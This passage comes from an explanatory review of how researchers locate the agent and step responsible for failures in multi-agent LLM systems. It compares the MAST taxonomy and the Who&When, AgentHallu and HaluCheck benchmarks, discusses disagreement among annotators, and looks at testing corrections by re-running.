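The second definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make message 1 decisive too, since a run with no further mistakes would reach the right answer. The first two definitions would then give the same result for this log and most others.

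### Kinds of failure

Before asking where a run went wrong, researchers can ask what kind of failure occurred. The best-known list is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. They studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators, and refined the categories through repeated tests of whether annotators agreed. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The result was 14 failure modes in three groups:

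- problems of specification, which include repeating steps and losing the conversation history
- misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input
- problems of verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

Most of these are failures of reliability, not necessarily hallucinations.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs. It reports misalignment between agents at 32.3%, including 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification and 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input. Approving a wrong result accounts for 9.1% and stopping too early for 6.2%.

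These shares don't show what made the runs fail. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so the repetition may just be part of exploring a problem.

Some kinds of failure are also rare enough for a small study to miss. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broader categories, but finding 99% of the detailed labels took about 2,000 runs. The rarest labels included sycophancy and poor information sharing, which is surprising because experiments on conformity and hidden profiles produce both easily. They may seem rare here because a log contains only what agents wrote, and a fact that nobody mentioned is easy to overlook.

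The categories also depend on the type of system. MAST's categories come from teams that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different owners and keep their own private information. Some of MAST's modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise in that setting, and an act loyal to one owner may be a failure for another.

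*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) points out that MAST labels whole runs. MAST therefore can't be used to test whether a method finds the right step.

### Finding the agent and the step

Zhang and colleagues made the first such test, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 systems to answer questions requiring web research, files or calculation. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure.

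GPT-4o then looked for the responsible agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over the two kinds of log, with and without the right answer to the team's question.

| Method | Right agent, % | Right step, % |
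|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Choosing halves | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |

The best method for finding the step beat random guessing by less than three points, and reading the whole log did worse than guessing. Agents are easier to identify than steps, partly because each agent may act many times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

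Zhang and colleagues report that randomly guessing the agent is right 12% of the time for the hand-built team. That looks too low. Those logs involve at most five agents, so a random guess should be right at least 20% of the time. Reading the whole log would still be far more accurate than guessing.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method attributed the most errors to the web-browsing agent, as the experts had. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even though many individual attributions were wrong. But this is an easy test to pass, since a method that attributed every error to the web-browsing agent would also pass it.

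Later methods have improved on these results, mostly for steps. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), direct screening by a language model found the right step in 19.0% of the hand-built logs, compared with 8.8% for the best method in 2025. It found the right agent in 53.5%, about the same as before. All the methods in the paper were still much less accurate for steps than for agents.

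### Finding a hallucinated step

Who&When includes failures of every kind, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, concentrated on runs that ended with a plausible answer. When that answer was false, they looked for where the run first went wrong. They collected 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, some of which are teams, such as Magentic-One, and others single agents with tools. In 443 of the trajectories, a hallucination made the final answer wrong.

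Annotators sorted the errors into five categories with 14 subcategories. Tool-use errors, for example, include missing calls, unnecessary calls, wrong arguments and calls that conflict because the agent made them at the same time. Liu and colleagues use the decisive-error definition to identify the responsible step.

Thirteen models judged whether each trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, at which step the hallucination began. The table shows how often they found the right step.

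| Category | Trajectories | Random guess, % | Average of five proprietary models, % | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | 9.6 | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Retrieval | 82 | 8.8 | 34.6 | 45.1 |
| Reasoning | 118 | 10.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 |
| Human interaction | 73 | 7.4 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Tool use | 103 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| All | 443 | 8.7 | 35.7 | 41.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall accuracy, at 41.1%. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, hardly better than guessing.

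Tool use was the weakest category. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, a figure the paper's summary wrongly presents as the best model's score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, at 19.4%, and GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below random guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty tracking how each call changes the agent's environment. A missing call may be especially hard to locate because it isn't in the log.

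Reading one step at a time raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's score for reading the whole trajectory, but used more than three times as many tokens. GPT-5 was less accurate on longer trajectories, finding the right step in 40.3% of those with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with at least eleven.

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary logs. To make the test harder, Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B all gave the same verdict, then tested the same four models on the rest. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the solutions behind the suggested labels that annotators checked, which could have moved the labels towards the two models' judgments and raised their scores.

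### Do newer models do better?

HaluCheck partly answers this question by testing whether models can find the turn where an error began. Qiu and colleagues planted each error in a single turn and rewrote the later turns to fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right turn in 76.2% of the English trajectories it was scored on and 54.9% of the Chinese ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.1% on a different test, but results from models scored on both tests show that most of the gap between that and the English result comes from differences between the tests.

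| Model | Right step in AgentHallu, % | Right turn in HaluCheck, English, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 54.3 |

HaluCheck scores the location only when a model has recognized that the trajectory contains an error, while AgentHallu counts an unrecognized hallucination as a failure to find the step. If a model recognizes 80% of faulty trajectories and locates the error in 76% of those, it locates the error in only 61% of all faulty trajectories. A single planted error in an otherwise sound trajectory may also be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

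HaluCheck's rule can favour a model that notices only the obvious errors, because those are probably the easiest to locate. This might explain why the small Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best Chinese score, 68.1%. The Chinese labels are also less reliable than the English ones. People who checked samples of the planted errors judged 84% of the Chinese errors valid, compared with 92% of the English ones.

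On the English test, newer models do only slightly better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about six points higher than the much older Llama-3.3-70B. Neither test includes the strongest current models.

A model that does well on HaluCheck may not do well on AgentHallu, even on the simpler task of recognizing that a trajectory contains an error. Across the 14 models that Qiu and colleagues tested, accuracy on this task had a correlation of only 0.17 between HaluCheck's English trajectories and AgentHallu's. The share of faulty trajectories that each model caught was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.87.

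### When people disagree about the culprit

All these scores depend on the human labels being right, but people often disagree about where a run went wrong. Liu and colleagues' annotators initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory contained a hallucination, but 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Their guidelines also depart from the formal definition, because when several agents made mistakes, annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious one, which might not be the earliest decisive error.

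Some disagreement comes from missing information. The logs in Who&When record what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the logs. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and found that adding the inputs and system descriptions raised attribution accuracy from 54% to 66% for agents and from 17% to 30% for steps. Even with complete records, their annotators' first labels agreed only moderately well on steps, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

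People can also disagree because a task has more than one reasonable solution. If an agent writes code to answer a question, one expert may accept the approach while another thinks it was a mistake not to search the web first. To study this, In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. The experts disagreed on up to about 60% of cases. The researchers kept all the marks and ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, so a developer could start with the steps all three had marked.

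In and colleagues argue that models looked poor at attributing errors mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer for each failure. When they sampled a model's verdict several times, the verdicts included many of the steps that different experts had chosen. The argument is plausible, but accepting more answers and allowing more attempts would also raise a random guesser's score, so the improvement has to be judged against that higher baseline. Sampling several models doesn't settle which one is right either, since the judges in *MAESTRO* (2026) attributed failures to different causes even when they had identical inputs.

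### Testing a correction

The decisive-error definition describes an experiment in which someone corrects one step, runs the rest again and sees whether the team succeeds. Annotators usually imagine the result instead of running the experiment, but some automated methods do run it. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), AgenTracer's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logs that they had labelled by replaying corrected runs and by planting faults.

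Chen and colleagues let an attribution agent re-run the original system from the steps it suspected. This raised its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the error from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 to 73 of the 220 runs. The gain could be due to chance.

A language model may respond differently each time, so a single re-run can be misleading. Suppose the checker in the tunnel example catches the wrong date 30% of the time. If an experimenter corrects the planner's remark about Belgium and re-runs the rest with the researcher's error still in place, the team will succeed 30% of the time, and in those runs the harmless remark will look decisive. With three harmless mistakes before the real one, and one re-run for each, the chance that at least one looks decisive is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An experimenter who picks the earliest correction that works therefore tends to blame too early a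 step.

A fairer test would run the team several times from the same step, both with and without the correction, and compare the success rates. The uncorrected runs show how often the outcome changes anyway, as a reflection control does in debate. If the team succeeds in 30% of runs with the wrong date and 90% with the right one, correcting the date raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. Several steps can each have such an effect, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose one as the sole cause.

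Testing every step of a 130-step log, with ten runs that correct the step and ten that don't, would take 2,600 partial runs. A rough guess at where the error occurred can reduce that number. When GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-built part of Who&When, its guess was within five steps of the experts' choice 43% of the time. Testing only the guessed step and the five on either side would take 220 partial runs, but more than half the time it would miss the step the experts blamed.
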